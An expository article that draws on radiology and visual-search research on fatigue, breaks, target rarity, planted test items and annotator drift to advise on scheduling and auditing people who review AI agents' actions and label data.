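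The people running a screening programme need to know how many false alarms the shift avoids for each cancer missed. If a reader detects about 8 cancers per 1,000 women at the start of a session, the central estimate implies 0.6 fewer per 1,000 by the end, along with 14 fewer recalls, or roughly 22 fewer recalls for each additional miss. The second reader may still catch the missed cancer.

Readers also chose when to stop. Someone whose attention was fading could take a break, and the cases they might have misread became the first of their next session. Restricting the analysis to long sessions doesn't remove this bias, because the readers in those sessions all felt able to continue. The researchers also reported that check only for recalls and reading time, not for detection. The results are good evidence that experts can safely decide for themselves whether to go on, within the margin of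 error above, but much weaker evidence that an employer could safely require everyone to read 200 cases in a row.

### The Norwegian study

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, examined 2.9 million readings that 148 radiologists made of mammograms from 610,104 Norwegian women. They found a statistically significant fall in detection, which the English study did not. Between the 10th and 100th readings after a break of at least 15 minutes, detected cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, or 5%. False alarms fell from 5.4% to 4.6% of readings, a relative fall of about 15%, although the 2024 English paper quotes it as 19%.

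The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the English model, the odds of detection fall by an estimated 3.5% over the same stretch, from the tenth case to the hundredth, with a confidence interval from a 10% fall to a 1% rise. The Norwegian estimate of a 5% fall is well inside that range.

Backmann and colleagues also estimated hit rates and false-alarm rates for later positions, from which one can calculate discrimination and the threshold.

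| Position since the last break | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Discrimination barely changes over 300 cases, while the threshold for reporting a cancer more than doubles. Norwegian radiologists seem to have stayed about as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue but become less willing to report them.

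However, the Norwegian hit rates are too high because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had reported it, which left out cancers that both missed. Radiologists also sometimes read suspicious cases first, because staff had told them during a backlog which women looked suspicious. They detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a batch, against 3.8 beyond position 66. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their main model, but moving suspicious cases to the front also makes cancers rarer among the rest. Fewer detections late in a batch could therefore partly reflect fewer cancers, and rarity can itself make readers require stronger signs before reporting a cancer.

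In the statistical model, shorter reading times accounted for just 17% of the fall in detection, although the median time per case dropped from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 at the 150th. Telling readers to slow down might therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

### Why test sets show bigger changes

Cancers are so rare in screening that researchers need hundreds of thousands of cases to study misses. Many instead assemble a test set with a much higher proportion of abnormal images than in clinical practice. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) re-examined six such studies, combining two of them, to look for changes during a session. Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal.

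| Images | Cases per session | Change in hit rate (points) | Change in false-alarm rate (points) | Change in time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41* | −3 | −9% |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | −5 | Not recorded |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 | −27* | −18% |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 | −7 | −23% |
| Mammograms | 27 | +15* | −8* | −16% |

*Statistically significant.

Performance on the shortest set improved in both respects, probably because readers were still getting used to the test. A planner who compares someone's first 20 items with their next 20 could therefore mistake warming up for resistance to fatigue.

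The CT result is by far the worst, and the most likely reason is pace. Each scan consisted of 20 images that scrolled past at a fixed speed, so radiologists could not spend longer on a doubtful spot, whereas the English mammogram readers could look for as long as they liked. The CT radiologists gave the lowest possible suspicion score to 10% of the scans with a nodule (a small growth in the lung) in the first 25 cases, and to 41% in the last 25. But the CT study used only a few case orders, so harder nodules may have happened to come late, and a 41-point loss is too large to assume in other settings.

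The stakes are also lower in a test set than in clinical screening, because the readers' decisions affect no patients. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced readers who knew this recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the cases when they were free to choose. The usual recall rate at a woman's first screening in Australia is about 10%. Some of the excess was reasonable, since readers may have expected a test to contain many cancers. Even so, a reader's threshold in a test, and the way it changes, may be poor evidence of what happens at work.

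People probably can't keep up their performance for as long when the images are complicated, though the evidence is thin. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* (Jones, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), 43 mammogram readers interpreted 125 breast MRI scans and were shown the correct answer after each one. Their agreement with the correct answers tended to worsen when they read more than 50 scans in one go. Fifty scans take roughly an hour, since the median time per scan was 56 seconds for readers with MRI experience and 78 seconds for those without. Readers chose how many scans to read at once, so those who read large batches may have done worse because they were in more of a hurry.

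Tomosynthesis is also demanding because it images the breast in thin slices, which gives the reader hundreds of views instead of four. In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, Chen, Sudin and colleagues (2023) filmed the eyes of 23 readers as they read 40 cases, at an average of 2.81 minutes each. The average blink lengthened over the session from 49 milliseconds to about 64. Longer blinks are a common sign of fatigue in drivers, but the readers' accuracy did not change significantly.

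The study doesn't establish that tired readers perform just as well. The confidence interval for accuracy runs from a fall of about 40% in the odds of a correct verdict to a threefold rise. Readers also rested for around six minutes about every 40 minutes, while the experimenters copied data. The study does suggest that a supervisor shouldn't treat signs of tiredness as a measure of errors.

### The length of the working day

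A reader just back from lunch may have been at work for five hours. Studies that measure time since a break can therefore miss the effects of a long day, which look rather different from the effects of going without a break.

*Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of the time of day at which radiologists in Rhode Island read mammograms. The study covered 97,671 screening examinations and 18 radiologists, according to The Hospitalist. Among radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recalling a woman after tomosynthesis rose by 11.5% with each hour, a rate that would more than double the odds if it continued for eight hours. More experienced radiologists showed no such rise.

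Recalls rose with the hour of the day in Rhode Island, whereas in England and Norway they fell with time since a break. Tired novices may become less able to dismiss harmless shadows, or less confident about doing so, which could explain the rise in Rhode Island. But the Rhode Island study is observational, and the time of day is only a rough guide to how long someone has been working. Workload may matter more. AuntMinnie's *Could DBT help with caseload-related fatigue during pandemic?* reports that the time-of-day effect shrank when radiologists had fewer images to read during the COVID-19 pandemic, though much else about their work changed at the same time.

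Tests in which the same people read the same images before and after a day's work give better evidence that discrimination suffers. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) gave 40 radiologists and trainees 60 bone examinations, half of which showed fractures. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen fracture looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen healthy bone, so a change of threshold alone doesn't affect it. The area fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, this corresponds to a fall in d′ from 1.70 to 1.48.

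*Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* adds that, on some of these images, readers took longer late in the day to fix their eyes on the fracture. They therefore had more trouble finding the fracture, as well as deciding what they saw.

Two years later, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, found a similar decline with the fixed-speed CT scans described above. When readers could move through a scan freely, they took no longer to search it after a day's work than before. The researchers suggest that controlling the display may offset some fatigue. That is plausible, but the test with free movement used only ten scans, all containing a nodule, and measured speed rather than accuracy.

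Experience seems to protect people from the effects of fatigue, but not completely. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that trainees' accuracy in the CT study fell from 79% to 75%, while fully qualified radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that trainees also lost more accuracy than qualified radiologists in the bone study. In another experiment, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours were as good at detecting major fractures as a matched group who had not. But a group of 12 radiologists and trainees scored 0.926 on bone X-rays during the day and 0.806 after a night shift, when they had also lost sleep.

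Clinical records show more errors towards the end of long shifts. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study of 8,062 scans that trainees interpreted during shifts of more than ten hours. Senior doctors made major corrections to about 1% of the earlier reports but 2% of those from the last two hours. In a larger set of 2.9 million examinations, major errors were more common on longer shifts, on busier ones and late in a shift.

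In a subset of data from the CO-OPS trial, women whose mammograms were read in the evening were 1.07 times as likely to be recalled, but the time of day had no significant association with cancer detection.

Good scheduling may prevent some of the damage from fatigue. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that limits shifts to 12 hours and gives staff 24 hours off before a night shift. Seniors there corrected junior radiologists' emergency reports no more often at night than by day. But the juniors also wrote fewer reports per hour at night, about 20 instead of 26, so it isn't clear how much the rest periods helped.

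### Choosing sessions and breaks for AI reviewers

The screening evidence does not support forcing experienced people to stop every half-hour when they control their own pace. Researchers have suggested several limits on batch size, which differ a good deal but become more similar when converted into time.

| Suggested limit | Work | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cases (CO-OPS trial) | English mammograms | 30 to 45 minutes |
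| 60 to 70 cases (Backmann and colleagues) | Norwegian mammograms | About 30 minutes |
| 50 cases (Jones and colleagues) | Breast MRI | 45 to 65 minutes |
| Several sessions of up to 200 cases, if readers wish (2024 analysis) | English mammograms | 2 hours or more per session |

None of these limits comes from an experiment that assigned people to sessions of different lengths. The closest is an airport study described in the 2024 paper. One group of baggage screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time, while the other worked for up to an hour and could take breaks when they chose. Both groups found the same share of simulated threats. But screeners got worse over time when images came quickly.

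For self-paced work, a reasonable starting point is to suggest a break after about an hour and let experienced reviewers continue if they want to. The limit should be in minutes rather than items, since labeling 60 tweets might take ten minutes, while 60 reviews of an agent's code might take a whole day. New reviewers and those with complicated items should have shorter sessions. So should anyone who can't control the pace, though giving them that control would probably help more than an extra break.

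Evidence from mammogram readers is optimistic when applied to most people who check AI systems. Readers in England each examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, take an annual test, and hear about cancers they missed. Someone who labels data for a few weeks has little of this training or feedback, so their employer has less reason to assume that their performance will hold up for two hours.

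The length of the working day deserves at least as much attention as the breaks within it, because a short break in the eighth hour is unlikely to undo the effects of the previous seven hours. People tested before and after work discriminate less well afterwards, and this loss is harder to correct than a shifted threshold. Planners can schedule the most difficult items early, give novices less to do late in the day and avoid assigning reviews to anyone who has gone a night without sleep.

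Breaks also change the standard that reviewers apply. If reviewers behave like mammogram readers, they will flag more items just after a break and fewer as the session continues. Teams should therefore randomize the order of items. If a team always rates one model's outputs first thing in the morning and another's before lunch, part of the apparent difference between the models could come from changes in the raters' thresholds. A second reviewer working in reverse order won't recover many missed targets, but can help an auditor separate the effect of an item's position from that of its content.

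Whether a rising threshold is welcome depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Avoiding 22 recalls for every additional missed cancer might be acceptable in a programme with two readers, where each false alarm means an anxious wait and further tests. When someone approves an AI agent's actions, a needless refusal may waste only a minute, while a wrong approval can permanently destroy data. More frequent breaks could be worthwhile there if they make people more willing to refuse, but nobody has yet tested whether they do.

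## Setting how often targets appear and planting test items

Breaks make reviewers readier to flag an item, and so does seeing targets more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published in 2005. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

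This effect can occur without fatigue. In laboratory watches such as Mackworth's, the signal is so brief that a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, the image stays in view until the reader moves on. People also adapt to rarity quickly. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) gave students 50 practice images with the share of targets planned for the test, so that their habits would settle before the measured trials began. Dismissing an image took about five seconds, so the practice lasted roughly four minutes. Rest is unlikely to remove an effect that sets in so fast, because targets are just as rare after the break.

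Detection also depends on how rare each kind of target is. In a game that Stephen Mitroff studied, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted only 27% of those rare items when they appeared, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Lack of practice may explain some of the gap, since players had hardly ever seen the rarest items. Either way, the result is discouraging for people who approve agent actions, because a harmful command can take many forms and a reviewer may never have seen most of them.

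### Planted mammograms in a working hospital

Students and game players have little reason to care about a miss. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested experts at work by planting 100 mammograms in the ordinary queue of a large hospital's screening service. Fifty showed a cancer confirmed by biopsy, either at the time or later. The other fifty came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. Some of the cancer cases were mammograms taken a year or two before diagnosis, on which a radiologist had missed the cancer.

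The researchers gave every case an invented name and record number and added the cases slowly, over nine months. The added cases raised the share of cancers in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who had all agreed to take part. None reported recognising a planted case, and they learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory, in one sitting of about three hours.

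| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c, calculated from these rates | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, unlike the difference in false alarms. The radiologists had missed 15 cancers at work. Seven of these were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight by at least one, so all 15 were possible to see. Tiredness is a poor explanation, because the readers did better during a three-hour sitting than in their normal work.

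However, the rarity of cancer wasn't the only difference between the laboratory and work. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have tried harder with what looked like real patients, so a lack of motivation can't explain the extra misses at work. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the consequences of a false alarm. At work, flagging a healthy woman would have meant further tests for her, but in the laboratory it did no harm. Readers might therefore have lowered their threshold for flagging a case in the laboratory even if cancers had been rare there, and the setting probably explains some of the 18-point gap. The apparent gain in discrimination is even less certain, because it could be due to chance with only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases.

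A better-controlled experiment is hard to design because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and few could spare the time to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues suggest planting the same cases among the mammograms of women whom a first reader has already recalled, a group in which cancer is much more common.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss lesions more often when lesions were rare, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

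### How rarity causes a miss

The usual explanation is the multiple-decision model, which the English screening researchers also used to explain falling recalls. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, developed it from earlier work on how people search an image. The model has four steps.

1. A quick first look ranks the regions of the image, partly by how much each resembles the target.
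2. The searcher attends to the highest-ranked region. If the evidence there exceeds their threshold, they report a target and stop.
3. Otherwise they reject that region and go on to the next.
4. If they reach their quitting point without having accepted anything, they report that there is no target.

In this model, making targets rarer raises the threshold in step 2, so the searcher rejects more of the targets they look at. It also makes them quit sooner, so they leave more regions unexamined. When Wolfe and Van Wert varied how often targets appeared, people's thresholds and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with it, but discrimination and the time they took to find a target did not. A single threshold for the whole image would not explain this pattern.

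The hit rate is then the chance of reaching the target before quitting, multiplied by the chance of accepting it once there. Suppose that when targets are common, a searcher reaches 97% of them and accepts 96% of those, finding 93% overall. If rarity lowers the share reached to 85% and the share accepted to 82%, the searcher finds 70%. These inputs are invented, but they reproduce the miss rates of 7% and 30% in the 2005 experiment. They also show why slowing people down is only a partial remedy. If it restored the share reached to 97%, the hit rate would rise to 80%, and most of the remaining misses would be targets the searcher had looked at and rejected.

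The balance between the two kinds of miss probably depends on what a reviewer of AI agents has to read. A one-line command leaves little to search, so most misses should come from the threshold. If an agent changes 30 files at once, the reviewer may quit before reaching the dangerous line. Error rates alone don't distinguish these cases, because quitting early can look like a higher threshold. A reviewer who searches less has fewer chances to mistake something harmless for a target, so false alarms fall along with hits.

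The model fits still images best. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* finds that early quitting does not explain the effect when the items move.

### When feedback makes the effect worse

The average threshold shift in Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis, 1.80, is in units that reflect how much thresholds vary between people, so one can't simply add it to c. Results varied widely between studies, and the researchers expect new ones to find shifts from 0.1 to 3.5. The shift grew by about 0.05 for each extra percentage point of difference in target frequency between the common and rare conditions. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Very few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, and dangerous agent commands are probably that rare.

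Telling people after every item whether they were right made the shift larger by 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn that "absent" is a safe answer. Summaries after each block of items had no detectable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

Without feedback, the threshold can move the other way. Levari and colleagues showed in 2018 that as one category became rarer, people sorting items one at a time began to include borderline items in it that they would previously have left out. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep answering "absent" without confirmation start to doubt their idea of the target. In search tasks, withholding feedback more often weakens or removes the usual effect than reverses it.

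Different AI checks may therefore go wrong in different directions. People who label text seldom learn whether they were right, so as toxic posts become rarer, they may start to call milder ones toxic. Someone who approves an agent's commands usually sees the work continue without trouble, which resembles feedback after every item and should push them towards approving more. Nobody has tested either prediction on the people who do this work.

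### Remedies and their costs

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several sensible remedies that have failed. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. Showing them half the items at a time did not reduce it, and neither did using an eye tracker to point out areas they had not yet examined.

Other methods do reduce misses, though often with drawbacks. The table combines results from Becker and colleagues, Kunar and colleagues, and Chen and Howe (2016). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the paper by Chen and Howe, also describes the experiment with bursts that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007.

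| Remedy | Extra work | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of frequent targets, with feedback | 400 images per 1,000 | As many as when half the images had targets | Rose |
| Probes scattered through the work | 50 images per 150 | Rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment, 68.7% to 74.4% in another | No detectable change |
| Catch trials instead of a second reader | None | Probably rose | Almost tripled, to about 20% |
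| Falsely telling people that they miss a lot | None | Rose | Rose |
| Stressing why the task matters | None | Rose | No detectable change |

In the burst experiment, people searched 1,000 simulated baggage X-rays, of which 2% contained a target. At ten points they saw a burst of 40 images, half with targets, and they were told whether their answers were right only during these bursts. With the bursts, people no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But false alarms rose too, so discrimination, the ability to tell images with targets from those without, stayed about the same. Later studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cervical samples for signs of cancer, found that bursts also improved discrimination. The benefit wears off within a few dozen images, so a single burst at the start of the day won't help for the whole morning.

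Becker and colleagues scattered the extra items instead. Their students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Occasionally they were shown a probe, an image with a known target, and the program then circled the target in red. Scattered probes worked as well as a burst of the same length. They are also easier to fit into a job, because each takes only a moment and they provide a running record of performance.

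An eye-tracking experiment showed how the probes helped. With probes, students looked sooner at letters that resembled the targets in the probes, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They still examined nearly the same number of letters, about 17 of 24, before giving up on an image without a target, and they were no less likely to reject a target once they had looked at it. In the multiple-decision model, the probes had mainly changed the ranking in step 1.

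Probes that contain one kind of target may not help people find other kinds. When students searched for two different letters and every probe contained the same one, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. If a team plants only commands that delete files, it should not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing a leaked password.

Becker and colleagues think that probes improve discrimination, because hits rose while false alarms did not. But their false-alarm rates were around 2% or less, which is too low to rule out a change of threshold, and they acknowledge that they could not calculate d′ for this reason. Results from harder tasks, which produce more false alarms, are less encouraging.

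Chen and Howe used such a task to test whether planted targets could replace a second reader. In one arrangement, two students searched every image for a blurred disc that resembled a tumour, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one student searched each image, and the time saved went to "catch trials", images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Students probably found more targets this way, but discrimination did not improve, and Chen and Howe advise against trying the method in a clinic. Their test may have been slightly unfair to the method, because with catch trials an image counted as flagged if either of two reviewers agreed with the searcher, so each false alarm had two chances to be accepted.

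The response times didn't fully fit the multiple-decision model either. Students took about 15 seconds to decide that a disc was absent whether targets were common or rare, although the model predicts quicker decisions when they are rare.

A second reader is useful only if the two readers miss different targets. If each misses 30% independently, the pair misses 9%. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that partners tended to miss the same targets, but Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips reported in 2021 that double reading reduced misses. *Errors in visual search* suggests that misses of clearly visible targets are almost entirely random, while people miss faint ones more consistently. If so, a second reviewer should be most valuable for dangers that are obvious once someone looks at them.

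Changing what people believe about the work takes less effort than any of these methods. Kunar and colleagues had volunteers without medical training search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained an added cancer. After each block, they told volunteers in one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, regardless of their actual performance. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but flagged more healthy images. Their ability to tell cancers from healthy images did not change. When the false feedback also criticised their false alarms, false alarms still rose, but misses no longer fell detectably. Telling volunteers that they were doing well had no effect. An employer who used this method would have to lie to reviewers indefinitely, although lowering the threshold for flagging an item could achieve the same result without deception.

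Stressing the purpose of the task looks better. Volunteers who read a passage about the harm of wrong diagnoses and the lives that research might save missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one. But with 20 people in each group, a modest rise in false alarms could have gone unnoticed. Professionals might also benefit less, since they may already know why their work matters. Signing a pledge to search carefully helped people look for letters but not for cancers. Money can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the tendency to miss rare targets.

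The largest improvement came from changing the question. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants picked the item that looked most like the target, whether or not they thought a target was there. This method selects an item from every image, but when other researchers added a second question asking whether that item really was a target, the low-prevalence effect returned. The method could still suit a reviewer who has to choose the riskiest of an agent's last 50 actions for someone else to investigate, but it does not help one who has to approve or refuse each action.

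### Why a half-target test gives too high a score

Teams often test their reviewers, or their explanations of model features, on a set in which half the items are targets. A few dozen items are then enough to estimate both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. But this also recreates the condition in which radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed 12% of cancers, compared with 30% when cancers were rare.

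In Peltier and Becker's study, the same 141 students had an average score (hits minus false alarms) of 0.56 when half the images contained a target and 0.40 when a tenth did. Students who scored higher in one condition tended to score higher in the other, with a correlation of 0.67. A test with targets in half the images can therefore help a manager choose the better reviewers, but it overstates how well they will do when targets are rare. No standard correction exists, because the size of the gap depends on the task, the feedback and how rare targets are in practice.

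How often targets appear also affects how likely a flag is to be correct, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. At the laboratory rates in Evans and colleagues' study, about 77% of flagged cases would be real cancers in a set where half the cases are cancers. In a queue with 1% cancers, the same rates would make only 3% of flagged cases real. A reviewer who moves from the test to live work therefore finds that almost every flag is false, which gives them a reason to raise their threshold for flagging.

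Sets in which half the items are targets still work for comparing two explanations of a feature, as long as the same raters judge both under the same conditions. To predict how well raters will do in live review, a team has to keep targets rare, as Anthropic did by planting a single dangerous command in each tester's session.

### Planting items without distorting the measure

Planted items can measure how many targets reviewers find, or they can help reviewers find more. These aims call for different designs.

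| | To measure detection | To improve detection |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Few enough that targets stay rare | Enough to make targets noticeably more common |
| Feedback | After the audit ends | Straight after each item |
| Kinds of target | In the proportions expected in live work | Every kind that reviewers need to catch |
| Position | Random, with the time on task recorded | Spread through the whole session |

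Planting items to raise the share of targets differs from planting them for an audit mainly in the number needed. To raise the share of targets among N items from p to q, a team has to add N(q − p)/(1 − q) planted targets. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, reaching 10% takes 110 planted commands, 25% takes 332 and 50% takes 998. An audit should use far fewer. Evans and colleagues roughly tripled the share of cancers but judged that a rise to 1% was too small to change how radiologists read. Because they planted so few, they had to wait nine months, and a small team may need to pool results across reviewers to get enough planted items for a useful estimate.

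Airports combine the two aims. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have caught one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system. A permanent scheme like this measures performance with the planted items in place, so its scores are weak evidence of how screeners would do without them. If a company plants items for one month and then stops, that month's hit rate may not last.

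Planted items also need to look like the rest of the work. Evans and colleagues replaced everything in a file that might have identified the patient, except the year of birth. A planted agent command should fit the agent's current task and arrive through the ordinary prompt. If reviewers learn to recognise planted items, the audit measures that skill instead.

The difficulty of the planted targets matters just as much. The easiest source is a list of past incidents that someone caught, but that list leaves out the ones people missed. Evans and colleagues avoided this bias by including cancers that an earlier reader had missed. A team could similarly include harmful commands that a reviewer approved and someone discovered later.

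The audit also needs harmless items, including some that look suspicious, to measure the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate. Ordinary commands can serve this purpose if someone has checked that they are safe.

A planted item must not cause damage when a reviewer misses it. The hospital blocked its planted mammograms from receiving an official report. The equivalent for an agent is to intercept the planted command after the reviewer approves it, so it never runs. The reviewer shouldn't see an error message, which would tell them they had just failed a test and might make them more careful for the next few dozen prompts.

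Teams should tell reviewers that audits take place, but not when. All 14 radiologists had consented to the study, and they still missed 30% of the planted cancers. Chen and Howe also told their students why the extra targets were there, because they thought a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Telling staff about the audits is fairer than keeping them secret, and if the audits are permanent, any extra care this produces becomes part of normal performance.

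## Keeping labels consistent across a long annotation job

Most labelling jobs have no known right answer, so a team can't test labellers the way it tests a reviewer by planting a dangerous command in the queue. Whether a tweet is negative, or one chatbot reply is better than another, depends on a written rule and how people apply it. Teams therefore have several people label the same items and report how often they agree, but over a job that lasts weeks, the agreement rate can stay high while the labels get worse.

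### Three students and seven batches

The Setswana tweets described earlier have an unusually detailed labeling record. Abdulmumin and colleagues trained the three students on 65 tweets, then gave them seven batches of 500. Each student labeled every batch separately, and the software logged the time of each label.

Their measure of agreement, a version of kappa (κ), is easy to convert into something concrete. If P is the share of pairs of labels that match, and people choosing at random among five labels would match a fifth of the time, then

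κ = (P − 0.2) / 0.8

The pooled figure of 0.76 did not show the fall from 0.92 to 0.60, which means the share of matching pairs dropped from about 94% to 68%. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

The students sped up from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, probably because of practice rather than because they were tired and rushing. The biggest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement hardly changed, and agreement fell most after their pace had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed on as on the others. A supervisor who watched only for rushing would have had no warning that agreement was falling.

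Tired people might also repeat their last label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students, who also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch onward. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

Long runs of the same label are weaker evidence of autopilot than they look, because run length also depends on how common each label is. If tweets come in random order and each label is independent of the one before, the average run length is 1/(1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. The finished dataset is about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.56. A student who began calling 60% of tweets neutral, 27% negative and 13% positive would average 1.8, even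 while thinking hard about every tweet. To check for autopilot, a team can shuffle each annotator's labels within a batch and count the runs again. Shuffling keeps the shares of the labels but removes any influence of one label on the next.

One label can influence the next even when the annotator isn't tired. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn examined three datasets and found that one label could make the same label more or less likely for the next item. Someone who has just marked several tweets negative may feel that a neutral one is due, as a gambler expects black after a run of red, and this shortens runs of the same label.

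The largest difference in the Setswana data involved timing. Abdulmumin and colleagues grouped the tweets by the time between the first and last students' labels.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ | Pairs of labels that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

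They suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly. They mainly recommend that everyone finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours.

### What else could explain the fall in agreement

The time gap is hard to separate from progress through the job. It averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, so the table may largely compare early tweets with late ones. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate the two, but Abdulmumin and colleagues don't report this.

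The figures also fit their explanation poorly. κ drops from 0.98 for labels given within a minute of each other to 0.80 for longer gaps, and stays there for up to a day. Energy and habits of interpretation presumably change over hours, so labels given half an hour apart should match nearly as well as those given within a minute. The middle groups are small, so this pattern is uncertain, but 0.98 is still remarkably high for a task with so many ambiguous tweets. To label the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, the students must have been working almost in step, perhaps in the same room. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may have talked, in which case 0.98 doesn't measure independent agreement.

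Time on task probably did not cause the drop in agreement. The students took more and longer rests in the later batches, so they were probably not labelling for longer at a stretch when agreement was lowest. General exhaustion is a plausible cause. The fifth batch ran from 10 to 18 April, when tests and deadlines clustered at the end of the university's first quarter, and the seventh ran into end-of-semester preparation. Coursework could have spread the labelling over more days and left the students with less attention for it. With only three students, all following the same university calendar, nobody can separate these effects from boredom or fading memory of the training.

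The later tweets may also have been harder to label. Agreement was nearly the same for short and long tweets, and for tweets that language-detection software ranked as most likely Setswana and those it didn't. But neither comparison measures irony, which blurred the line between neutral and negative. Unless the batches were random samples, the later ones may have contained more irony. The guidelines may not have settled these cases, since they reserved "negative" for explicit evaluative language, and irony is often evaluative without being explicit.

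Abdulmumin and colleagues expect that the same tweets would get much higher agreement under a better schedule. They could test this by having the students relabel the seventh batch in a quieter month.

### How shared drift hides

Suppose two annotators label 100 tweets, of which 40 are negative and 60 neutral. Half of the negative tweets are ironic, and the guidelines say that irony counts. At first each annotator follows the guidelines but makes a random slip on 5% of tweets. Later, one or both of them start to treat ironic tweets as neutral, with the same rate of slips. (The figures are invented.)

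| | Labels that match | κ | Ann's accuracy | Ben's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% | 95% |
| Late, only Ben has drifted | 74.3% | 0.49 | 95% | 77% |
| Late, both have drifted | 90.5% | 0.81 | 77% | 77% |

When both annotators drift, each finds only half of the negative tweets, but their agreement is the same as at the start. A supervisor would worry about the middle row, where one annotator is still right, and feel reassured by the bottom row. Adding a third annotator who hasn't drifted wouldn't fix the labels, because the other two would usually outvote the third on ironic tweets.

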